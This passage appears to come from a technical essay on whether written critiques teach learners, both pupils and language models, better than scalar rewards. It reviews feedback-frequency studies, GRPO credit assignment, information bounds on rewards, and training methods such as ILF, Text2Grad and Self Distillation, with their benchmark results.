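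Schmidt and Bjork describe a 1989 experiment in which people learned an arm movement that changed direction twice and had to take a set amount of time. One group found out its timing error after every trial. The other groups saw a graph of their errors after every 5 or every 15 trials. During practice, the group with feedback after every trial was the most accurate, and the 15-trial group was generally the least accurate. Two days later, in a test without feedback, the order was reversed.

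In a second experiment, by Winstein and Schmidt (1990), one group received feedback on every trial. The other received it on half of the trials, frequently at first and then less and less. The groups did about equally well in practice, but the group with fading feedback did better afterwards, and its lead grew with the delay before the test. It also did better when the test included feedback on every trial, so it is hard to attribute the other group's worse results to losing the feedback it was used to.

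Schmidt and Bjork suggest several ways frequent feedback could do harm. Feedback may become part of the task, so people struggle once it stops. It may keep them from paying attention to how the movement feels, so they never learn to detect their own errors. Or it may lead them to keep changing their movements between trials, so they never settle on a stable one. If the second explanation is right, the 15-trial group did well because its feedback was awkward to use and people had to judge most of their attempts for themselves.

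Later research has been less favourable. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite did report support for the hypothesis in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, an experiment that varied the form and frequency of feedback. But Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) reviewed the evidence and couldn't confirm that the reversal was general. It appeared only with particular laboratory tasks, extensive practice and a kind of learning in which people adjust one quantity of a movement, such as its timing. A more recent pre-registered analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, compared tests soon after practice with delayed tests and detected no significant change. In a golf-putting experiment, *Autonomy support and reduced feedback frequency have trivial effects on learning*, reducing feedback made little difference.

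The evidence no longer supports a general rule that frequent feedback harms learning, although a nonsignificant result doesn't prove that there is no effect, and one golf experiment can't settle the matter. Marschall and colleagues conclude only that trainers needn't give feedback after every attempt, since giving it less often does no harm, and this more modest claim seems safer.

The hypothesis also treats feedback purely as information. Abbas and North compared groups of golfers who got different feedback on their putting. Those who heard about their good putts were the most confident and accurate, and they were still ahead a week later. As with Page's encouraging remarks in the classroom, motivation can produce part of a benefit that seems to come from information.

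Findings about arm movements may not apply to essays. The motor experiments mostly varied how often people received feedback, not how much each message told them. The feedback was usually a measurement of error, with no explanation or suggested fix. In a technical report on feedback and transfer, Ohlsson warned that most research on feedback had concerned motor skills and so supported few generalisations about cognitive ones. In Schmidt and Bjork's article, the study closest to essay writing is Schooler and Anderson's 1990 study of people learning LISP, a programming language. Less frequent feedback made them worse during practice and better on a later test, but a single study is weak evidence when the pattern has been so inconsistent elsewhere.

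### What the first premise becomes

Given these experiments, "teach" in the first premise needs to be separated into two meanings, improving the next attempt and producing a lasting benefit. Comments that identify where an error is and how to fix it usually improve the next attempt, if the learner understands them and they don't contain too much detail. The simulation experiments support this better than the peer review studies, in which comments offering solutions were associated with more revision in one data set but not in the other.

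The claim about later independent work depends on three conditions. The comment has to teach something that the later task also requires, and a correct answer to one analogy doesn't do that. Practice must include the difficult situations that good advice helps people avoid. Learners probably also need to do some of the checking and exploring themselves, perhaps with feedback becoming rarer as they improve. The evidence for this last condition is the weakest, since it rests mainly on what people did during practice in the factory simulations and on a motor-learning effect that often fails to appear. No experiment reviewed here varied all three conditions together.

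A pupil told to "turn both fractions into sixths" will probably get 1/2 + 1/3 right on her next try. But if she has learned only to use sixths, she will be stuck on 1/4 + 1/5.

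## What a scalar reward tells a language model

The third premise, that a scalar reward leaves out information useful to a model, is plainly true of a single reward. But training compares the rewards of many attempts, and the comparison can reveal patterns that no single reward contains. How much of this information the model still lacks depends on how training compares the rewards and how many attempts it can include.

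### Where the number comes from

When people judge a model's answers, developers usually ask which of two answers is better. A reward model then has to turn these rankings into scores. Most do so with the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), then

probability that an evaluator prefers A = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

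When two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that an evaluator prefers either one is 50%. A lead of 1 raises the probability for the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Developers adjust the reward model's weights to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the gap between two scores affects the probability, so a score of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with another answer's score.

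The training data record which response an evaluator preferred, but not why. Suppose someone prefers one summary of an email because it mentions the deadline. If that summary is also longer, the recorded choice fits a preference for length equally well. Thousands of other comparisons may show which explanation is right, but if the better summaries are usually longer too, the reward model will partly learn to reward length.

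Models still learn a lot from rankings. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights. After this kind of training, it followed instructions better and wrote less toxic text than GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size.

In mathematics and programming, a program can often assign the reward by comparing the final answer with a known one or running tests on the code. This avoids a reward model's errors, but the reward is often just 1 or 0, and a 0 may have a trivial cause. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, mentions attempts that fail because of one incorrect tool call or a final answer without the required formatting.

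### How GRPO compares attempts

GRPO calculates an *advantage* for each attempt:

advantage = reward of the attempt − average reward of the group

Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the size of the update but not the argument here.

Say a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The average reward is 2/8, or 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failed attempt has −0.25. Training then moves the weights in the direction

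sum over attempts of [advantage × sum over tokens of ∇ log p(token | earlier text)]

where ∇ log p is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the token's probability fastest. Every token of a correct attempt gets the same push of 0.75, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to a mistake that the model corrected two lines later. The effect of the push does vary, because a token with a probability of 99.9% has almost no room to rise.

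Working out which parts of an attempt caused its success or failure is called *credit assignment*. GRPO does this only by comparing attempts. If a step appears in all eight, its pushes add up to 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0. If it appears in both correct attempts and two failed ones, they add up to 1. Roughly, treating a step as the same wherever it occurs,

total push on a step = attempts with the step × (their success rate − the group's success rate)

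A wrong turn that appears in one correct attempt and three failed ones gets a total push of zero. If it appears only in one correct attempt, training reinforces it, as Karpathy complained. Over many groups these accidents tend to even out, and a wrong turn that lowers the success rate gets a negative push on average. The reward can therefore expose a faulty step eventually, but this takes many attempts, and they have to differ. If all eight attempts share the same misconception, comparing them can't expose it, while a critique of any one of them could.

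### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts score 0, the average is 0, every advantage is 0 and the weights don't change. The same happens if all eight are correct. When each of N attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of a group without any signal is

p^N + (1 − p)^N

Song and colleagues use this formula for attempts that a model has revised after a critique, but it applies to any pass/fail reward. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, all eight attempts in a group fail with probability 0.95^8, or about 0.66, so the model learns nothing from about two thirds of groups.

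Even when a group produces a signal, each reward carries little information. A pass/fail reward carries at most one *bit*, which is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. It carries less when the outcome is easy to predict. If the success rate is p, the maximum is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

| Success rate | Groups of eight with no signal | Most information per attempt |
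|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 0.01 bits |
| 1% | 92% | 0.08 bits |
| 5% | 66% | 0.29 bits |
| 25% | 10% | 0.81 bits |
| 50% | 0.8% | 1 bit |
| 95% | 66% | 0.29 bits |

Developers can choose problems that the model solves about half the time, but the problems it can't yet solve are often the ones they most want it to learn.

### One bit against feedback on every token

A model gets far more information per token from learning to predict text than from a scalar reward. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that prediction provides up to 16 bits per token early in training and about 3 bits by the end, when the model can guess much of what comes next. A pass/fail reward for an attempt of 10,000 tokens provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, and the maximum is lower for long tasks, where attempts can run to a million tokens.

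If rewards deliver so little information, a model should need little space to store what it learns from them. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports experiments that fit this prediction. LoRA leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. In one experiment, a model with 8 billion weights made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which at one bit per attempt comes to about 320,000 bits. The smallest version of LoRA added only 3 million weights, yet training them worked as well as training the whole model. This doesn't prove that the model absorbed only 320,000 bits, because a small change may have been enough if it already had most of the skills it needed.

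Counting bits also doesn't measure how useful they are. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that its figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that much of the text on the internet, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is of little value. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that rewards work well because their few bits all concern success at the task, while most of the information in text concerns something else.

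The post is openly speculative, but it reports two observations that we would not expect from a simple count of bits. Models can improve markedly in as few as ten training steps with rewards. Rewards also work better than repeatedly training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, even though imitation gives the model a target for every token.

The same caution applies to critiques. At three bits per token, a 100-token critique would carry about 300 bits, but many of those bits would describe its phrasing. A critique is more useful than a reward only if enough of the remaining bits help with the next attempt.

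### The cost of rare success

Song and colleagues put a lower bound on the number of attempts training needs when success is rare. Training moves the weights in the direction of a gradient, which is estimated by averaging over attempts, so part of each update is noise. In the simplest case, failed attempts contribute zero to the gradient. For any one component of the gradient, the average contribution per attempt is then proportional to the success rate p, while its typical size (the root mean square) is proportional to √p. The signal-to-noise ratio per attempt is therefore at most about √p.

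The number of attempts needed for a reliable estimate grows as the inverse square of that ratio, so it is at least on the order of 1/p. It takes on the order of 20 attempts at a success rate of 5%, and 1,000 at 0.1%, just to determine which way one component should move. The exact number depends on how much certainty the developers want.

This result comes from an idealised model of training in which rewards are 0 or 1, the policy is a simple function of learned features, and all attempts come from the initial policy. The estimate also uses the raw reward, without subtracting a group average. Subtracting it would let failed attempts contribute a little, but this shouldn't make much difference when nearly all of them fail. Sampling only from the initial policy matters more, because in real training early successes raise the success rate, so later estimates need fewer attempts. The bound therefore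 shows why training can be slow to start, but is much less informative about the rest of the run.

### How much better could other feedback be?

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of feedback on a stylised problem. A learner has to find a hidden sequence of L reasoning steps, with S options for each step. The paper measures difficulty by the longest series of attempts in which, before each attempt, two possible solutions fit all the feedback so far but disagree about the reward for that attempt. The last column of the table gives an example with ten options and five steps, ignoring constant factors.

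| Feedback on each attempt | How difficulty grows | Ten options, five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are correct | S^L | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | S × L | 50 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The full correct answer | Constant | 1 |

With only a right/wrong verdict, the learner has to try whole sequences. If it is told the position of the first error, it can find the correct first step in at most ten tries, keep it and move on to the second. If it is given the correction, it doesn't have to search within each step either.

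Xu and colleagues also prove that language feedback is no harder to learn from than reward, so long as it distinguishes between any two hypotheses that imply different rewards. They assume that the learner can interpret the feedback and that the feedback doesn't systematically favour a false hypothesis, though a bad critic's feedback easily could. Their learner keeps a set of hypotheses and discards those that conflict with the feedback, without changing any weights. GRPO doesn't work this way, so the savings in the table may not carry over to it.

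The example also supports the case for scalar rewards. By far the largest saving, from 100,000 to 50, comes from knowing the position of the first error, which a score could convey by counting the correct steps before it.

### Making rewards denser

Developers already use several kinds of reward that give more information than pass or fail. *Step-level rewards* score each step of a solution, so training can make a faulty step less likely without doing the same to the good steps before it. *Fine-grained rewards* score separate qualities, such as relevance and factual accuracy, and can score each sentence. With a *rubric* or checklist, an evaluator scores an answer against a list of criteria, such as whether a summary mentions the deadline.

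Training on only a rubric's total score discards the verdicts on individual criteria. With ten yes/no criteria, an answer that scores 7 failed three of them, but there are 120 possible sets of three. The ten separate verdicts can carry up to 10 bits of information, while their total can carry at most about 3.5.

Feedback can be extremely detailed without a written critique. The most detailed numerical feedback in common use is the token probabilities of teacher models, which many recent models learn to match. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Qwen3's developers used large teachers to train small students and reported better results than with reward training, in about a tenth of the computing time.

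### Turning a critique into numbers

Wang and colleagues' method, Text2Grad, starts with a written critique but ends with numbers. GPT-4o first reasons about an attempt, then writes a critique and lists the good and poor stretches of text, or spans, that the critique supports. The team trains a smaller reward model to produce critiques and lists of the same kind. Each token in a good span then gets a score of +1, each token in a poor span gets −1 and all other tokens get 0. The basic update is

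sum over tokens of [score of the token × ∇ log p(token | earlier text)]

In the earlier example, "Don't include n" would become a score of −1 on the `+ 1` in `range(1, n + 1)`. The team feeds the scores into Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reward method that limits how far each update can change the model. PPO also passes some of a token's score back to the tokens before it.

The team compared Text2Grad with ordinary PPO, which used one score per attempt, and with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from ranked pairs without a separate reward model. The summary scores measure overlap with summaries written by people. The code scores are the percentage of problems solved, averaged across four tests. The question-answering scores are the percentage of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's answer.

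| Training | Summaries | Code | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, one score per attempt | 0.262 | 62.5 | 32.4 |
| DPO, ranked pairs | 0.224 | 61.0 | 32.6 |
| PPO, one score per step | 0.254 | 60.3 | Not tested |
| Text2Grad without written reasoning | 0.275 | 59.2 | 28.6 |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1 | 34.7 |

Text2Grad scored highest in every column, though its lead over PPO was modest for code and question answering. Step-level rewards did slightly worse than one score per attempt, so giving more scores per attempt doesn't always help. The paper doesn't test step-level rewards on question answering because long answers often have no clear steps to score.

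Another variant, which marked about 70% of the tokens in a summary instead of about 30%, scored only 0.196. Many of the extra tokens it marked were words such as "the" and "of", which had little to do with the summary's quality.

### Is the advantage in the language or the density?

Performance dropped without written reasoning, and Wang and colleagues conclude from this that language is essential to their method. On code, the version without reasoning did worse than the 61.1% the model solved before any of this training. But in both versions the policy receives only +1, 0 and −1, and never reads the critique. The reasoning presumably helps because it leads to better labels. On code, 84% of the tokens that the reward model marked as faulty matched GPT-4o's labels when GPT-4o had reasoned first, compared with 75% when it hadn't. This supports having the critic reason in writing, but it doesn't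 show that the policy needs to learn from written feedback.

*From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) separates the two more clearly, in an experiment outside language models. A program had to find a hidden path across a grid with only four rounds of feedback. Twenty-six people took part, and some wrote comments such as "Go above the clock", which a language model converted into labels for individual squares.

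The program found the exact path in 25.5% of runs when people had instructions on how to write useful comments, and in 25.0% of runs when it received correct labels for every square it visited. It never found the path when people wrote comments without the instructions, or when it received a correct score for the whole path. The comments therefore seem to have worked mainly by identifying good and bad squares, which numbers could do just as well.

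After the first round, however, comments reduced errors more than the correct labels did. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues attribute this to people mentioning squares that the program hadn't visited. People can use comments to suggest something the learner hasn't tried, which they can't do with a reward because it only scores what the learner did. By the fourth round the correct labels had reduced errors more, so the benefit of comments was temporary, at least on a small grid.

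A language model may benefit more from such proposals, because it can choose among far more possible attempts. Text2Grad loses this benefit when it turns a critique into scores. A −1 on `+ 1` makes that text less likely but doesn't specify a replacement. Here the model would probably arrive at `range(1, n)` anyway, since few alternatives make sense. In a long proof, lowering the probability of a bad step might leave thousands of other bad steps possible. A teacher's token probabilities can point to a better step without a written critique, but this requires a teacher that can produce one.

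So the third premise is true of a single pass/fail reward but much weaker as a claim about numerical rewards in general. The density of the feedback accounts for much of written critique's advantage in these experiments. The clearest exception is when a critique suggests something the model wouldn't have found by itself.

### Many cheap attempts

A model can also make up for how little information each reward carries by practising far more than any pupil could. A pupil who spent ten minutes on each attempt and worked eight hours every day would need about 18 years to make the 320,000 attempts in Thinking Machines Lab's experiment. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained mainly with automatic checks on its answers, made 5.3 million attempts, which would take the same pupil about 300 years.

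Marks give a pupil little information partly because she gets so few of them. A model can get hundreds of thousands of rewards, which weakens the analogy with classrooms.

But repetition is less practical when each attempt takes a million tokens, and it can't replace a critique when success is extremely rare. At a success rate of one in a million, 5.3 million attempts would produce only about five correct answers.

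## Training on revised answers and on the critiques themselves

The fourth premise is that training can turn a critique into a benefit that lasts without it. Training changes a model's weights by making some text more or less likely after a given prompt, so anyone who wants to train on a critique has to choose both the text and the prompt. Researchers have tried three combinations. For the request for the numbers from 1 to n, they would be:

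| Method | What the prompt contains | What training makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the revision | The request | `range(1, n)` |
| Condition on the critique | The request and "Don't include n" | `range(1, n + 1)` |
| Predict the critique | The request and `range(1, n + 1)` | "Don't include n" |

Conditioning on the critique can work even though it trains the model to write the faulty code, because the same training also pairs good code with praise, and the model can learn from the contrast.

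### Imitating the revision

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) used revisions to train GPT-3 to summarise Reddit posts. For each post, a model wrote a summary, the researchers wrote feedback on it, and the model wrote 20 revisions with the feedback in its prompt. A program picked the revision whose meaning was closest to the feedback. The team then trained GPT-3 to produce that revision with only the original post in its prompt, so what it learned at this step couldn't depend on seeing the feedback.

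After training on 100 revised summaries, GPT-3 wrote summaries that human judges preferred to those written by Reddit users 51% of the time. Training on unrevised summaries gave 44%, but the test used only 100 posts, so each figure has a standard error of five percentage points.

The result was less impressive in a larger experiment. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, named the method Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) and hired annotators to write feedback on 5,000 summaries and also write their own. Judges preferred the model's summaries to the annotators' 31.3% of the time after training on revised summaries, 27.3% after training on unrevised summaries, and 28.9% after training on the annotators' summaries.

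The annotators wrote better summaries than the Reddit users, which explains part of the drop from 51%. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that the feedback also contributed. In 2022 the researchers wrote it themselves and often spelled out what the summary should include, whereas the annotators' comments were more varied.

It is also unclear how much of ILF's four-point lead over unrevised summaries came from the critiques. Judges preferred the model's revisions to the original summaries 59.4% of the time when it revised without feedback and 63.9% of the time when it revised with feedback, so roughly two thirds of the improvement over an even split came from having a second try. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on revisions made without feedback, which would have separated the two effects.

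The team also compared ILF with a scalar method. They trained a reward model on the annotators' preferences between pairs of summaries, then used it to pick the best of 64 summaries for each post. This beat ILF, although it requires generating 64 summaries each time. When the ILF model wrote the 64 summaries, judges preferred the reward model's pick to the annotators' summary 50.8% of the time. It seems that the critiques improved the candidate summaries and the preferences improved the choice among them.

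Programming is a better test, because revisions can be checked automatically. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, started with 321 simple Python problems on which a model with 6.1 billion weights had failed all 30 attempts at each. A pass/fail reward would have taught the model nothing from those attempts. Annotators wrote feedback on failed programs, and the team trained a copy of the model to revise programs, using 44 human-written examples. Given feedback on 128 further problems, the copy found a working revision for 61% of them.

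Training the original model on the resulting 78 programs raised its success rate on new problems from 26% to 36%. Training it on the data set's own correct solutions to the same problems lowered the rate to 22%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the revisions were easier to learn from because they were closer to what the model already tended to write. Training on revisions written by people gave 33%, but a test of 100 problems is too small to distinguish that from 36%.

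Both the content of the critiques and who wrote them mattered. Before any training, the model repaired 13.8% of the failed programs within ten tries when given the right feedback, and 4.0% when given feedback shuffled among problems. When InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, wrote both the feedback and the revisions, the trained model solved 19% or 25% of new problems, depending on the prompt, which was no better than the 26% it solved before training.

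These early experiments required a model that could use feedback. Scheurer and colleagues tested this ability by asking models to remove particular words from a sentence. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, while a version with 6.7 billion weights did so about 8% of the time. In the more recent experiments described below, much smaller models can revise well enough to learn from the results.

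### Conditioning on the critique

ILF discards the critique once it has a revision. Several other methods keep the critique in the prompt during training, including those in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) and *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues). Tayal and colleagues rank training methods by how much of the critique they preserve, and place these methods at the top.

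Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, offer the most direct comparison with scalar rewards. Their model makes an attempt, a critic comments on it, and training then makes that same attempt more likely when the comment comes before the request. The comment acts as a description of the attempt that follows. By Bayes' rule, a model that learned this perfectly would have

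p(attempt | prompt, critique) ∝ p(attempt | prompt) × p(critique | prompt, attempt)

Suppose a model includes n in 90% of its attempts and omits it in 10%. The critic writes "Correct" on about 95% of the attempts that omit n and mistakenly on about 5% of those that include it. The share of "Correct" attempts that omit n is then 0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05), or 68%. With "Correct" in its prompt, the trained model should therefore omit n 68% of the time instead of 10%.

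This also shows how to use the model when nobody has written a critique. Luo and colleagues put praise in the prompt before the model answers, drawing it at random from a pool of favourable comments. Putting "Don't include n" there would make the model more likely to include n, since in training that comment came before code that included it.

The formula can only reweight attempts the model already makes. Luo and colleagues hope that language will let the model go beyond them. If some attempts received "correct but slow" and others "fast but wrong", the model might combine the two and respond sensibly to "correct and fast", even if no attempt in the data had received that feedback.

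In a second stage of training, the model makes new attempts with praise in its prompt. The critic comments on each attempt, and the model trains on the attempts paired with these new comments. If the critic criticizes an attempt instead of praising it, the model learns to associate that attempt with the criticism.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics using critiques from GPT-5-nano. For comparison, they trained the same model with GRPO, using scores that GPT-5-nano gave each attempt. The comparison is unusually fair because the critiques and the rewards came from the same source. Training with critiques raised the average across five mathematics tests from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and to 38.7% after the second, compared with 38.4% for GRPO.

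The difference of 0.3 points is a tie, because in a separate test, changing only how many attempts the model made between updates moved the critique method's average by 3.4 points. Preserving the whole critique, which Tayal and colleagues say keeps the richest signal, therefore gave no clear advantage in accuracy.

Luo and colleagues offer a possible mathematical explanation. They show that conditioning a model on a fixed piece of praise has the same target as training it with a particular scalar reward and a penalty for moving away from the original model. The reward is the log-probability that the critic would give that praise. Conditioning on critiques during training keeps their detail, but always conditioning on "correct and clear" when generating answers uses little of it.

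The method also relies on scores and correctness checks more than the paper's title implies. The team used the critic's scores to decide which comments counted as praise. In the first stage, they kept only problems with both correct and incorrect attempts, and chose one correct and one incorrect attempt per problem.

The model did learn to behave differently in response to different comments. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, it solved 68.5% when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when the prompt contained harsh criticism. The untrained model solved 63.8%. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of the model's answers contained code, compared with 22.7% when the comment was praise. This responsiveness can cause problems in the second stage. Praise for concise answers led the model to write shorter and shorter ones, and training was unstable until the team removed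 comments about length.

Luo and colleagues also tried *critique fine-tuning*, which trains a model to write the critique, given the problem and the attempt. When the critiques were brief comments from GPT-5-nano, the model's average score on the five tests fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. They note that the method can work well with detailed critiques.

### Moving the revision into the first attempt

Song and colleagues developed two methods, one that trains a model on revised answers and one that trains it to predict critiques, and combined each with ordinary rewards. In both, the model attempts a problem, receives a critique and tries again, and GRPO rewards both attempts. The researchers found that these rewards alone teach a model to revise but often do little to improve its first attempts.

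The first of their methods, which they call Self Distillation, adds an update that makes a good revision more likely when the prompt contains only the original problem:

sum over revisions of [(reward of the revision − average reward of the first attempts) × ∇ log p(revision | original prompt)]

GRPO would normally subtract the revisions' average reward from each revision's reward. If only one of eight first attempts is correct but all eight revisions are correct after the critiques, the average reward is 1 and every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. The model then learns nothing from eight correct answers to a problem it usually fails, and this happens more often when the critiques are more effective.

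Subtracting the average reward of the first attempts avoids this. That average is 1/8 in the example, so each correct revision gets an advantage of 0.875. The advantage shrinks as the first attempts improve and reaches zero when they are all correct and the critique is no longer necessary.

Another option would be to compare each revision with the attempt it revised, but the difference would be zero if both were correct, even when the model still failed the problem most of the time. A single first attempt is also a noisier baseline than the average of eight.

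The model wrote the revisions with a critique in its prompt, so they aren't a representative sample of what it writes without one. The standard correction multiplies each update by the ratio of the revision's probability without the critique to its probability with it. But small differences at each token multiply over a long attempt. On problems from AIME24, a competition for strong high-school students, the average difference in log-probability was 142, which corresponds to a factor of more than 10^61. The correction would therefore let a few revisions outweigh all the others.

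Song and colleagues therefore left out the correction. This biases the updates, but training was more stable and the final model was more accurate than with the versions of the correction they tried.

If the baseline is removed as well, and rewards are 0 or 1, the method reduces to imitating successful revisions, much as ILF does. Song and colleagues tested this version on Knights and Knaves and on mathematics, and it did worse than Self Distillation on both. A baseline lets training make failed revisions less likely, whereas imitation ignores them.

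### Predicting the critique as an extra task

The other method, Feedback Modeling, keeps the rewards for both tries and adds a penalty for failing to predict what the critic wrote:

penalty = −log p(critique | problem, attempt)

The team multiplied this by 0.2 and subtracted it from the reward objective. The model never trains directly on a corrected answer, so it isn't obvious why its answers should improve. One reason is that the critiques provide a target for every token even when all the attempts in a group fail and GRPO produces no update. Another is that the model uses the same weights to predict critiques and solve problems. To predict "you assumed Avery was truthful without proof", it has to represent that mistake internally, which could help it avoid the mistake.

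Song and colleagues show, in an idealised setting, that rewards can leave parts of the model's internal representation almost unchanged early in training, and that predicting sufficiently varied critiques changes those parts. They don't prove that these changes lead to better answers. The setting is the same one they use to show that rare success requires on the order of 1/(success rate) attempts.

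A model trained this way can also criticise its own attempts after training. This self-criticism further raised its accuracy on Knights and Knaves and MATH500, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

### Results on puzzles, mathematics and writing

The learner was Llama-3.1-8B, and the critic was Qwen3-235B, which has about 29 times as many weights. For mathematics and logic, the critic had instructions to identify mistakes, give concrete hints in under 200 words and end by stating whether the attempt was correct. The table gives scores on first attempts, made without any critique. Puzzle and mathematics scores are percentages, and writing scores are out of 10. Training sets are in brackets.

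| Test | Untrained | GRPO, single attempts | GRPO, with critiques and revisions | Self Distillation | Feedback Modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
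| AIME24 (DAPO) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| AIME24 (DeepMath) | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Both methods beat both versions of GRPO on every test, but the margin varies widely between tests. On Knights and Knaves and Shortest Path it is more than 40 percentage points, far too large to be explained by which 200 puzzles the team used for testing. On MATH500 it is 2 to 8 points. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 5.8% to 8.8% amounts to less than one extra problem solved.

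The Shortest Path task shows how a critique can help when training on rewards stalls. The model has to find a route through a grid with blocked cells, or answer "infeasible" if there is none. Song and colleagues observed that under ordinary GRPO the model came to answer "infeasible" for every grid. That answer is sometimes right, so it earns some reward, and once every attempt gives it, GRPO has no better attempt to compare it with. Both versions of GRPO finished at about 38%, as would be expected if about 38% of the test grids had no route. A critique that points out an open cell can prompt the model to try a different answer.

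Binary Matrix is the exception to the rule that rewarding revisions does little for first attempts. The task is to give the distance from each cell of a small grid to the nearest 0. GRPO with critiques and revisions did so well on it that the special methods added little. The untrained model solved 0.1% of these puzzles with or without a critique, so the result doesn't come from critiques helping at the start. Perhaps it helped that GRPO also credits a first attempt when its revision succeeds, so a nearly correct grid could earn a reward it wouldn't have received alone.

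The team also compared these methods with Feedback Descent, which uses feedback to rewrite the model's prompt without changing its weights. It made almost no difference on the puzzles and did worse than GRPO on MATH500, but on LitBench it scored 8.25, well above GRPO's 6.83. On WritingBench it scored 5.30, below the untrained model. Some of what a model learns about stories from critiques may therefore be advice about this particular judge's preferences that is short enough to fit in a prompt.

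To test whether the wording of the critiques mattered, the team replaced each one with a single sentence stating whether the previous answer was correct. The model still made two attempts and trained on its revisions, but Self Distillation did clearly worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. Its advantage therefore doesn't come only from the extra attempt or from training on revisions. With GRPO alone, the full critiques made little difference to first attempts on Knights and Knaves. The model needed both the full critiques and a training method that used its revisions to improve its first attempts.

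### How much of the benefit stays

All these scores measure retained benefit, because the model had no critique when it answered. Song and colleagues also report accuracy after a critique, which shows how much the model still gains from one. The MATH500 figures are for training on DAPO.

| Training | Knights and Knaves, first attempt | After a critique | MATH500, first attempt | After a critique |
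|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 11.9% | 37.6% | 58.3% |
| GRPO, with revisions | 35.2% | 63.6% | 52.3% | 69.2% |
| Self Distillation | 80.2% | 89.6% | 54.8% | 72.5% |
| Feedback Modeling | 88.0% | 91.0% | 56.7% | 77.1% |

On Knights and Knaves, a critique adds 28 points after GRPO but only 9 after Self Distillation and 3 after Feedback Modeling. With those two methods, the model has already learned most of what it could from the critic. On MATH500, a critique still adds 18 or 20 points after the same two methods, about as much as it added before any training. The untrained model with a critique scored 58.3%, slightly higher than either trained model without one. Some of each gain comes from having a second try, but that is true on Knights and Knaves too.

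The likely reason is that the same procedure solves every Knights and Knaves puzzle, so a critique of one puzzle, such as advice to test each assumption for contradictions, also helps with the next. In mathematics, an error in adding two large numbers or in choosing an inequality may have little to do with the next problem. Students given the correct answers to verbal analogies faced a similar limit.

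Song and colleagues likewise attribute the larger gains on puzzles and stories to the similarity between training and test problems. Less similarity would also explain the smaller gains on WritingBench.

### Advice or answers

The results on puzzles are strong evidence for premise 4, but weaker evidence that critiques beat rewards, because the critic could supply information that the model trained with GRPO had no access to. Qwen3-235B was not given the solutions, but it could often work them out. In one critique that Song and colleagues reproduce, it lists every cell on the route from start to finish, so Llama only had to turn the list into "right, down, down, down". In another, it corrects a sum that Llama had added up wrongly, and the correct total is the answer to the problem.

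When Llama trains on its revised answer, it is close to imitating a solution by a much larger model. The test with correct/incorrect verdicts can't rule this out, because it removed the critic's knowledge as well as its advice.

Yet copying individual answers couldn't have produced scores of 80% to 90% on new puzzles. Late in training, Llama's first attempts at Shortest Path checked neighbouring cells one by one, much as the critic had recommended. It's unclear whether Llama needed critiques to learn this or would have learned it just as well from worked solutions. Training it directly on Qwen3-235B's own solutions would help to answer that, but the team didn't make that comparison.

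## Using the model that has read the critique as a teacher

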